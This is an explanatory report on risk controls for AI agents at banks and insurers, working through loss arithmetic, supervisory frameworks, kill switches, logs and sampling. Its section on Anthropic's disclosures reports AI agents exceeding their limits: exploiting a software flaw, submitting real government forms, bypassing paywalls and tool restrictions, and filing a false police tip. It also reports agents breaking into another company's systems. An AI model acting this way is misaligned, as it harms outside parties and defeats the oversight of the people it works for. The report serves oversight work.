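Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that a bank's agent may do something unexpected while pursuing its assigned goal, creating a weakness that can be hard to spot in real time and get worse as the agent continues. Her article is an opinion piece, but Amazon's bill shows that a loss can go on for months even at a company with many engineers.

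### Anthropic's report on Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the behaviour it found into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that was restricted or required a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

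Most of these failures happened in Anthropic's model evaluations, where no business depended on the result. In one, described in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version was unavailable, the model submitted the real form instead.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes one case from internal use. An Anthropic researcher gave Claude a task that needed data from a US state, and Claude obtained data that visitors were supposed to pay for. Employees anywhere might give an agent such a task, so this is the part of the report most relevant to other companies. It would also be easy to miss, because the employee received the requested data and the task looks like a success unless someone checks how the agent got it.

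Anthropic calls it "persistence" when Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false police tip during an evaluation in which it generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled it in with a false claim that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description.

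| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was closer to twelve weeks, and nearly nine-tenths of it passed before Anthropic knew.

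The missing control was a limit on what the agent could submit. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its author forgot to include. Software that allows only listed actions would have blocked the form even if nobody had thought of police tips.

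The safeguard that did work belonged to the police, whose website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police have not explained why the tip was marked as spam. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude left the name and contact fields empty, which may have helped. Anthropic could not have relied on this, and a better-written tip might have taken up detectives' time.

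### Why the tip took 72 days to find

Anthropic had records of what its models did, but for weeks nobody checked them for attempted break-ins, until another company's failure prompted a search. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company began reviewing transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

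The first review began on 23 July and covered cybersecurity tests. It found incidents dating back to April, and Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. But the review missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while preparing files for an outside organisation, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone undetected for about seven months.

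Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. On 9 September the company reported finding no other case of similar or worse severity. It discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The discovery doesn't necessarily contradict the report, since a form in a spam folder is much less serious than a break-in. But a company that searches its logs for break-ins can easily overlook an agent that fills in the wrong form.

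The cybersecurity tests are poor evidence of how agents behave in companies, because the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The detection times are more informative, because Anthropic took months to find some incidents despite having extensive records and specialist staff. An insurer that keeps its logs for only 30 days would no longer have had any record of those incidents to search.

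After these discoveries, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations and dropped some public tests or moved them offline. It also restricted its web tools and built software to detect and block the behaviours it had found. For the test that produced the tip, it ended the automated process and added another validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

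Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate measure that is a full runtime control. A classifier, software that sorts actions into types, checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could shorten detection from months to seconds for behaviour the classifier recognises, but it may not recognise the use of an ordinary form on an ordinary website.

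### What delay would cost the insurer

The claims agent's loss depends on how long a fault lasts:

loss = payments per hour × hours × share of payments that are wrong × average loss per wrong payment

1. The agent makes 2,000 payments a day, or about 83.3 an hour.
2. In four hours it makes about 333 payments.
3. If all of them are wrong and each loses $500, the loss is about $167,000.
4. In five minutes it makes about seven payments, for a loss of about $3,500.

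Removing the agent's access to the payment system five minutes after the first wrong payment, instead of four hours after it, would therefore save up to $163,000.

Several assumptions make these figures a worst case:

- Every payment is wrong.
- Every payment is at the $500 limit. If the average were $180, four hours would cost $60,000.
- The whole of each payment is a loss, although an overpaid customer was usually owed something.
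- The insurer recovers nothing.
- No other control, such as an hourly ceiling, steps in.

The calculation could understate the loss after a power cut because it spreads payments evenly over the day, while claims for spoiled food arrive in bunches. If the agent made 300 payments an hour after a storm, four hours could cost $600,000. The figures also leave out the cost of investigating the fault and answering complaints.

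A smaller fault is more likely to last. The right-hand column below assumes that 1% of payments are wrong and that each wrong payment loses $180.

| Time until the agent stops | Payments made | All wrong, $500 each | 1% wrong, $180 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 | $3,500 | $13 |
| 4 hours | 333 | $167,000 | $600 |
| 13 hours, as long as the AWS outage | 1,083 | $542,000 | $1,950 |
| 72 days, as long as the Philadelphia tip went undetected | 144,000 | $72 million | $259,000 |

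The $72 million loss is not realistic, because the finance department would surely notice $1 million a day going to the wrong people. The $259,000 loss is quite possible, and it is more than the insurer would lose in four hours of wholly wrong payments. Losses from the small fault would exceed that four-hour loss after about 46 days. A fast stop switch protects the insurer against the large fault, but the insurer will find the small one only if someone regularly searches the payment records.

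### What the cases cannot show

Public cases are a poor guide to which failures are common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, gathers 188 cases it classes as damage by agents without an attacker. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary of the research, gives the breakdown. Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 involved companies. It recorded real damage in 137 cases, so it could not establish any in at least 51 of the 188. Of the 137, 65 involved deleted data.

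Deletions may be common, but they are also hard to miss, so they may be overrepresented among known cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 10 deletions and 90 small runs of overpayments in a year, and companies notice all the deletions but only one in ten of the runs. The known cases would be 10 deletions and nine runs of overpayments, so deletions would look like the main problem despite being a tenth of the total. In nearly all of Cyera's cases, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository. The claims agent has access to neither, so these cases provide little evidence of how it might fail.

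The known cases are also skewed toward those that someone made public. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on social media, whereas a bank that lost the same data would probably consult its lawyers before saying anything publicly. The AWS outage became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. An expert quoted by Reuters and cited in Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. The suspicion comes without figures, but it is credible because Anthropic's first search missed the January incident.

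The average known detection time also understates the true average, because it leaves out failures that nobody has found yet. An agent that began overpaying customers in July and is still doing so unnoticed in December does not appear in any collection of cases. Agents that worked properly are missing too, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the cases.

It is also uncertain how many of these failures a control would have prevented. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company cases. That assumes the person would have refused, which participants in Yan's experiment often failed to do. A second engineer at AWS might have trusted a colleague and approved the plan to rebuild the environment. Software rules also have limits, since a $500 cap would not stop the claims agent from paying $400 to a customer who was owed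 $180.

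## What financial supervisors and the law expect

Financial supervisors have begun asking how banks and insurers control AI agents, but little of what they have published is binding. The main texts differ in which companies they cover and what happens to those that ignore them.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Banks | Not enforceable, and excludes agents |
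| OCC framework, November 2026 | Examiners of national banks | Creates no requirements for banks |
| Financial Stability Board practices, October 2026 | Financial institutions worldwide | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that use high-risk AI in the EU, among others | Law, with fines |

APRA's letter to Australian firms comes closer to a demand than the first three, because APRA said it would use enforcement where appropriate.

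### The US guidance that left agents out

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how American banks should manage their models. The FDIC, the third federal banking agency, adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" in the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

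Agents would have fitted the new guidance badly anyway. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score is an estimate of this kind, but the claims agent's main output is a tool call. The agencies also exclude software that follows fixed rules, such as a policy engine enforcing a $500 limit. A bank's model risk team that kept strictly to the guidance would therefore review neither a payment agent nor the control that checks it, so another second-line function, probably operational risk, would have to review both.

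The exclusion did not free banks from managing the risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agencies still expected existing risk management and governance practices to inform the controls on such systems. Including agents in the guidance would not have created a duty, since the agencies do not criticise banks for departing from it. But banks lacked an agreed description of good practice. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

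The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. In May, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). State bank supervisors published a framework for their own examiners in September. By October, all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls, according to a Reuters report cited in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). For a few months, a national bank could face questions about its agents without a federal text on AI to guide its answers.

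### What OCC examiners may look for

The OCC published its framework on 4 November 2026 with a short bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new name for all artificial intelligence, whatever its capability. The framework has 16 components, and its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

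A bank may write down what an agent is for, what it may access, which actions it may take alone and when it must stop and ask. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks put these limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a bank could replace "Handles small claims efficiently", which it cannot test, with "Pays each spoiled-food claim once, up to $500, to the account on file". It could test the second version by attempting a second payment, a payment of $501 and a payment to a different account.

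The OCC also says examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the claims agent pays a valid claim for $620, which is over its limit. The customer receives what the insurer owed, nobody complains and there is no loss to report, but the limit did not stop the payment. This test is better than counting losses, because a loss report contains only the out-of-scope actions that went badly. Applying it means comparing what the agent did with what it was allowed to do, as Crowell & Moring recommends.

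**Human controls.** The OCC distinguishes between a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a "human on the loop", who actively monitors the agent as it acts and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose between them based on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes.

**Performance monitoring.** Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Averages can hide such events. If the claims agent paid every claim twice on one day of the year and worked perfectly on the other 364, duplicates would make up less than 0.3% of its payments but could still cost $1 million.

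The OCC also recognises that an agent can do harm while technically running normally. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists safeguards against this, including rate limits and circuit breakers, which halt a system when its activity passes a set level. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds least privilege and kill switches. Most of these are runtime controls, so an examiner might at least ask about them.

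Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions, because they may have to show that human oversight worked. Steptoe suggests checking whether the bank could identify the customers affected by a mistake and reconstruct what the agent did. This is practical advice from law firms, but it follows closely from the OCC's concern with evidence that controls keep working.

**Internal audit and independent challenge.** Independent challenge means questioning by people who do not run the system, often the second line. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC notes that some consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or more substantive audit or challenge. The phrase "may warrant" is weak support for a request for a larger audit budget. Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough when a supplier's update or a new prompt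 can change how it behaves.

Internal reporting is perhaps more useful to a risk team. Morrison Foerster says these reports may include significant changes, control exceptions and incidents. If the claims department had to report significant changes, the operational risk team would learn that the payment limit had risen from $50 to $500, and could replace its outdated assessment of the pilot.

### The four risk tiers

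The OCC's tiers help examiners decide how much scrutiny a use of AI deserves. They depend on seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, and the system's autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and origin. Crowell & Moring reproduce the profiles and examples.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy, hard to reverse, high impact | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions |
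| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, with a person monitoring | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, reversible, limited sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data, fully under human control | General questions from employees |

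The OCC does not supervise insurers, which in the United States answer mainly to the states. If a national bank used an agent like the claims agent to pay refunds, the agent would fit best in Tier 1, because it could send $1 million a day without approval and the bank might not get the money back. The $500 limit on each payment could support Tier 2, but that argument would be stronger for the pilot, which could lose at most $2,000 a day.

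Other agents at the insurer would fall into different tiers, and the same agent could move between them:

| Agent | Closest tier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent, paying alone | 1 | Moves money without approval |
| Claims agent, with a handler approving every payment | 2 or 3 | A person decides, but claim files can include medical details |
| Coding agent that can change the payment software | 2 | The OCC lists coding help with internal code changes here |
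| Agent that sorts a handler's inbox | 3 | Sees customer data, but mistakes are easy to undo |
| Agent that answers staff questions about holidays | 4 | Takes no action and sees no customer data |

Under the second row, a company can move an agent to a lower tier by adding an approver, even one who approves everything. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Before accepting the lower tier, an examiner who takes the warning seriously would ask how often the approver says no.

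The tiers are illustrative, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC assigns no fixed set of controls to any of them. Two banks could therefore both put their payment agents in Tier 1 and still control them quite differently.

### How much force the framework has

The framework creates no new requirements or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that most of its language is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A vendor would therefore be wrong to advertise a product as meeting the OCC's requirements for agents.

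An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. According to Crowell & Moring, OCC and FDIC standards in force since 2 November 2026 allow this only for an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough.

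Suppose an examiner finds that nobody can quickly stop a bank's refund agent, which has so far worked well. She can raise this with the bank, but she could issue a formal finding before any loss occurred only if the missing stop switch met the financial-risk criteria. A possible loss of $1 million a day might not seem material at a very large bank. She would have an easier case if the agent had already broken a consumer protection law, because using AI does not change the bank's legal obligations.

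The law firms nonetheless advise banks to prepare for examiners' questions. The firms earn fees from this work, but the advice is reasonable, because a bank that cannot say what its payment agent is allowed to do has a problem whether or not the OCC can penalise it.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally, and its decisions are not legally binding. It published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a draft on 10 June and in final form on 15 October. The FSB describes the 12 practices as a menu, and a smaller or simpler firm may need only some of them. The right-hand column applies each practice to the claims agent.

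| Practice | For the claims agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Board and senior management set the direction | The board decides whether it accepts automatic payments |
| 2. Policies and processes for managing AI risk | The agent appears in the ordinary risk reports |
| 3. Clear responsibilities | The head of claims owns it |
| 4. Continuous learning | Risk staff learn to read its logs |
| 5. Risk assessment at the start and afterwards | A new assessment follows a higher payment limit |
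| 6. Suitable choice of AI | Fixed rules do any work that needs no model |
| 7. Data governance | Policy records are accurate and medical details secure |
| 8. Explainability, or controls that compensate for its absence | Payments have a cap because the model's reasons are uncertain |
| 9. Testing and ongoing monitoring | Software searches for duplicate payments |
| 10. Human oversight | Written conditions decide which payments need approval |
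| 11. Cyber and technology risk | Staff rehearse an attack hidden in a claim form |
| 12. Third-party risk | The supplier gives notice before changing the model |

Practices 9 and 10 matter most for agents that are already running. The FSB links the level of monitoring to the importance and risk of each use. It links human oversight to the same two factors, and also to the autonomy, complexity and explainability of the use. An agent that pays claims would therefore need more monitoring and oversight than one that drafts letters.

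The June draft already treated agents as a special problem. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports the FSB's concern that an agent could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. It also cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were adopting agents. More than half of those were still running pilots, so some of the firms the FSB was addressing could still choose their controls before launch.

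The final version is tougher on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* describes the changes.

| Subject | June draft | October final version |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight relevant to the risk | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| Approval | For high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds | Clear triggers based on risk |
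| Agents and staff | Firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Agents "do not reason like humans" |

Dropping the "synthetic employees" comparison was probably right, although it would have reminded firms to give every agent a manager and to close its accounts when they stopped using it. But a manager can reasonably expect an employee who has worked well for a year to do the same next month. An agent's record is a weaker guide, because its supplier might replace the model overnight. According to the final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can also change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Risk teams therefore have reason to reassess an agent whenever someone connects it to another system.

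Industry groups had until 22 July to comment on the draft. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists responses from the American Bankers Association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association and the Association of German Banks, among others. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, began its letter by welcoming the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026). The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents partly because of feedback on the draft.

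InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final version, reports that firms should define the specific conditions that require human approval, based on the risks of each application. A rule that holds any payment to a bank account changed in the past week would meet this expectation, but a policy promising "appropriate human oversight" would be too vague.

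### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts legal duties on deployers, its term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. The duties most relevant to running agents are in Article 26 and apply to high-risk systems. A deployer must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it and report the problem if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
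- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, and they keep the logs with the records they must already keep under that law.

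Six months of logs would have covered the false Philadelphia police tip, but possibly not the January incident that Anthropic found about seven months later.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Companies should plan for that date, though the final text of the amendment could change it.

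The claims agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act because it pays for spoiled food, and the Act's list covers insurance systems only if they assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health cover. These duties might therefore not apply to it in Europe, even though it could belong in the OCC's most critical tier. The OCC's tiers depend heavily on what a system can do and whether the bank can undo its actions, while the EU's list depends mainly on a system's purpose and its effect on people's rights and safety. A European insurer that limited its agent inventory to high-risk systems would probably leave out the claims agent, which can spend $1 million a day.

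### Whether a person can review every action

Unlike monitoring, approval before each action can prevent the first mistake. Nobody watching the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have intervened in time. The claims agent is slower, but a supervisor who spent two minutes examining one payment would miss the next two or three, so she could stop a run of bad payments only after the first had gone through.

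According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC believes that large volumes of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may undermine human oversight. Yan's experiment on supervising agents also suggests that people stop reviewing properly when there is too much to review. National Law Review adds that a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an action.

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on:

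wrong payments caught = wrong payments × share sent to a reviewer × share the reviewer recognises

Suppose 20 of the claims agent's 2,000 daily payments are wrong. The insurer can have people review all 2,000, or only the 100 that set off certain triggers. The recognition rates and trigger quality below are invented.

| | Every payment | Triggered payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed each day | 2,000 | 100 |
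| Staff time at two minutes each | 67 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Wrong payments sent to a reviewer | 20 | 12 |
| Share the reviewer recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong payments caught | 4 | 9.6 |

In this example, reviewing a twentieth of the payments catches more than twice as many mistakes as reviewing all of them. Full review would catch more if its reviewers recognised more than 48% of the wrong payments. It would also catch more if the triggers picked out only four of the 20 wrong payments, because reviewers would then catch about three. The insurer could measure how well the triggers and reviewers perform by adding deliberately wrong test payments and counting how many reach a reviewer and how many the reviewer rejects.

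Triggers based only on amount, which Singapore's voluntary framework allows, would probably fail this test because they would miss small duplicate payments. It therefore helps that the FSB has moved from an example about transaction thresholds to triggers based on risk.

Supervisors disagree less than the debate might suggest. The OCC doubts that human approval works at high volume, and the FSB wants more intensive oversight of high-risk uses, but neither requires a person to approve every action. The EU AI Act doesn't require this in general either. It has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

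Reviewing every action is practical when actions are few and a mistake would be hard to undo. An engineer can reasonably approve each command that deletes data from a live system, provided she can see what it will delete. Reviewing every action is not practical for 2,000 small payments a day. Even a reviewer who sees only the exceptions must be free to reject them. If her manager judges her by how quickly she clears the queue, she has a reason to approve everything in it, and the audit trail will still show a human approval for every payment.

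## How a risk team can gain sight of agents

A risk team can count how often a reviewer rejects an agent's payments to spot one who approves everything, but only if the team knows the agent exists and can open the approval records. Five arrangements can help.

| Arrangement | What the second line can see | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory tied to credentials | Each agent with its own key or account, its owner and its tools | Agents that use an employee's login or run on a supplier's account | A delay before launch |
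| Shared gateway for tool calls | Calls from many agents in one format, including blocked ones | Calls that take another route | Engineering work, and one more system that can fail |
| Read access to logs | What an agent did and on whose authority | Anything nobody logged | Storage, privacy safeguards and analysts' time |
| Risk tiers with reporting thresholds | Large losses, near misses and changes to an agent | Losses below the threshold, and agents in the wrong tier | Constant upkeep |
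| Independent stop tests | Whether the agent stops, and how fast | Mistakes the agent makes while running normally | Interrupted work |

### An inventory tied to credentials

An ordinary inventory depends on people filling in a form, but an agent can run without being listed. A company can refuse to issue a key or account until the agent has an inventory entry with a named owner. If the key expires with the entry, abandoned pilots also lose their access.

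According to bank case studies in the FSB's June draft, some large international banks keep a central AI inventory in dedicated software, which can track approvals and show which models depend on one another. Banks with less AI have managed with spreadsheets. For agents, banks have added fields for each agent's identifier, the tools it can use and its guardrails. Some also "certify" a reusable agent for a defined set of uses. At the insurer, the claims department, call centre and pricing team might all use one agent that looks up power cuts. The risk team would assess it once, and if it developed a fault, the inventory would show all three places to check.

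Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports, citing anonymous sources, that several US banks are bringing agents into the programmes that already manage identities and access. The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. Such use is the main gap in the arrangement, because a coding agent that runs under a developer's login never requests a key and so never needs an entry.

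Slow approval can widen that gap by encouraging people to borrow a login. The insurer could create the entry and the key in one step for agents that read only public data, and keep the slower approval for agents that can make payments.

### A shared gateway and readable logs

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the FSB, explains how the bank wants to trace and restrict agents. The bank would distinguish agents' actions from those of people and ordinary software, and authorise riskier actions before they take effect. Its records would show who authorised an important action and how that authority passed from one agent to another. The bank is still building this framework and describes many of the practices as nascent across the industry, so the letter is better evidence of what a large bank thinks it needs than of controls that already work. For agents from outside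 suppliers, the bank may also depend on information that only the supplier has.

Logs are more useful to an analyst who knows what to count. JPMorgan Chase suggests looking for an agent that queries more databases or customer records than its task requires. The claims agent should read one policy per claim. If it reads 2,600 policies on a day with 2,000 claims, someone should explain the extra 600, even if every payment was correct. The bank also recommends reviewing patterns of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping.

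Read access to existing logs is probably the best first step for most risk teams. It adds nothing between the agent and the payment system, and in the hypothetical company with 100 agents it doubled the number the team could follow. Neither the agent nor the claims department should be able to alter the logs. According to Hindustan Times, banks are separating activity records from agents so that agents cannot alter the evidence of their actions.

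A gateway costs more, but it can block a payment as well as record it, so the security team and the business may be willing to pay for most of it.

### Risk tiers and reporting thresholds

No risk team can read every agent's logs closely, and many agents may not need such close review. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) covers a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 respondents who completed it, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The risk team should assign each agent's review tier itself, based on the agent's permissions, because a claims department, for example, may still be calling its agent a pilot.

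Reporting thresholds work badly when they apply to single losses. The insurer's $5,000 threshold missed the duplicate payments for this reason. If the agent made 20 duplicate payments a day of $180 each, a $5,000 threshold for a week's total losses from the same cause would trigger a report on the second day.

Even that rule works only after someone has found the duplicates, so some thresholds should use figures that software can send before anyone suspects a fault, such as the day's total payments or a change to the payment limit. Companies also need to define a near miss. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A UK insurer would have to decide whether a blocked attempt to change a customer's bank details counts as a near miss.

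### Testing whether an agent can be stopped

Hindustan Times reports that US banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it created. Identifying those processes matters because a task the agent scheduled may keep running after the agent stops.

Operational risk could test the claims agent's stop switch in four steps:

1. It chooses a quiet hour, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and tells a senior manager but not the claims department.
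2. It asks the person on call to stop the agent, and measures how long payments continue. At the agent's average rate, a 20-minute delay would let through about 28 payments, worth up to $14,000.
3. It tries the agent's key and looks for tasks that are still running.
4. It restarts the agent and checks whether any customer receives the same payment twice.

If a payment system sends $180 just before an agent is stopped, and the agent never receives the confirmation, it may send the money again when it restarts. JPMorgan Chase advises checking whether an agent can avoid such repeated attempts when a system it depends on fails.

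A real stop could be much more disruptive than a short test. If a claims handler needs ten minutes per claim, a day's 2,000 claims would take 333 hours, or about 42 full shifts. An insurer without 42 spare handlers might hesitate to stop the agent, even with good reason. The US banks are testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations.

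### Whether to begin with an inventory or with limits on access

Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for limiting access, told Help Net Security that "you don't need to start with a complete inventory". He would begin with an agent that can access data the company must not lose, and enforce one boundary this quarter.

The best argument for his approach is that a limit at the payment system also applies to agents nobody has listed, while an inventory entry does not change what an agent can do. An inventory also takes time to build. If two people together registered five agents a week, they would need 20 weeks for 100 agents, and employees would be building more in the meantime. If they worked in random order, the claims agent would wait about ten weeks on average while paying out up to $1 million a day.

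On the other hand, a company without a list of its agents cannot identify the most dangerous one. It may also break something if it sets limits without knowing which agents they affect. For example, if the insurer's payment system starts refusing an unfamiliar account, the insurer may learn from vets' complaints that the account belonged to an agent paying pet insurance claims. Limits alone also give the risk team very little sight of agents, because the team would not know whom to call about an agent or what share of agents it had assessed. Nandakumara himself says that a company should not run an agent in production if it can't name the owner, and checking this for every agent requires something very like an inventory.

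A list of the accounts that can make payments would address much of both arguments. The insurer could compile it in a day from the payment system's records, before knowing which accounts belong to agents. Suppose there are 14 accounts and nobody can explain three of them. The insurer caps all 14 at their normal daily totals, finds out who or what uses those three, and adds any agents to the inventory. It then does the same for the claims database. Agents would enter the inventory roughly in order of danger, with limits already in place.

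Starting with access is therefore better for a company that already has agents running. The risk team still needs the full inventory later, because an agent that cannot reach anything valuable today may gain a new tool next month.

### Who should own the controls

Arthur's column makes a good case for leaving controls with the teams that build agents. Those teams deal every day with agents that invent answers or reach the wrong system, and they can add checks as they build. They also know the work, so the claims department knows that two $180 payments to one customer may both be right if the power failed twice, while a central team might block the second. The FSB's draft also credits decentralised arrangements with flexibility and specialist knowledge.

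The best argument for a central function is the lack of central reporting, which Arthur also warns about. Arthur has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a central platform, but one of the FSB's case studies also supports it. A large, globally important bank found that decentralised development had limits as its use of AI grew over a couple of years. It then created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive, coordinates deployment, and applies the same risk, security and compliance standards across the bank. The case study gives no figures on failures before or after the change.

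That central platform team also chooses AI projects and speeds up their adoption, so it is part of the bank's first line and cannot serve as the second, however strict its standards are. The FSB's draft says it is essential that risk management, testing and audit stay separate from development teams, and that the people doing them have the skills and authority to challenge others.

At the insurer, a central team could run the gateway and keep the logs, while the claims department writes the rule for what counts as a duplicate. Operational risk would set the minimum standard for every such rule, choose the tests and read the logs without asking permission. It could also refuse to raise the payment limit and still stay independent, since limiting risk is ordinary second-line work.

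The risk team should not write or run the duplicate rule itself, because it would then be judging its own work. But a risk team that never builds anything can lose the ability to judge what others build, so it needs at least one person who could write the rule.

### What a clean sample can prove

A risk team that can read the payment records can check a random sample of them. If the agent gets a share p of its payments wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen payments are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can use this to work out how high the error rate could be after a clean sample:

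1. It looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a team reviews n samples and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 samples without an error. The table applies this to the claims agent's 2,000 daily payments, assuming each review takes two minutes.

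| Clean samples | Error rate is below about | Wrong payments a day that could remain | Review time | Days at 20 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 10 hours | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 33 hours | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 100 hours | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 1,000 hours | 1,500 |

After 3,000 clean samples, the agent could still be making two wrong payments a day, which might cost up to $365,000 a year.

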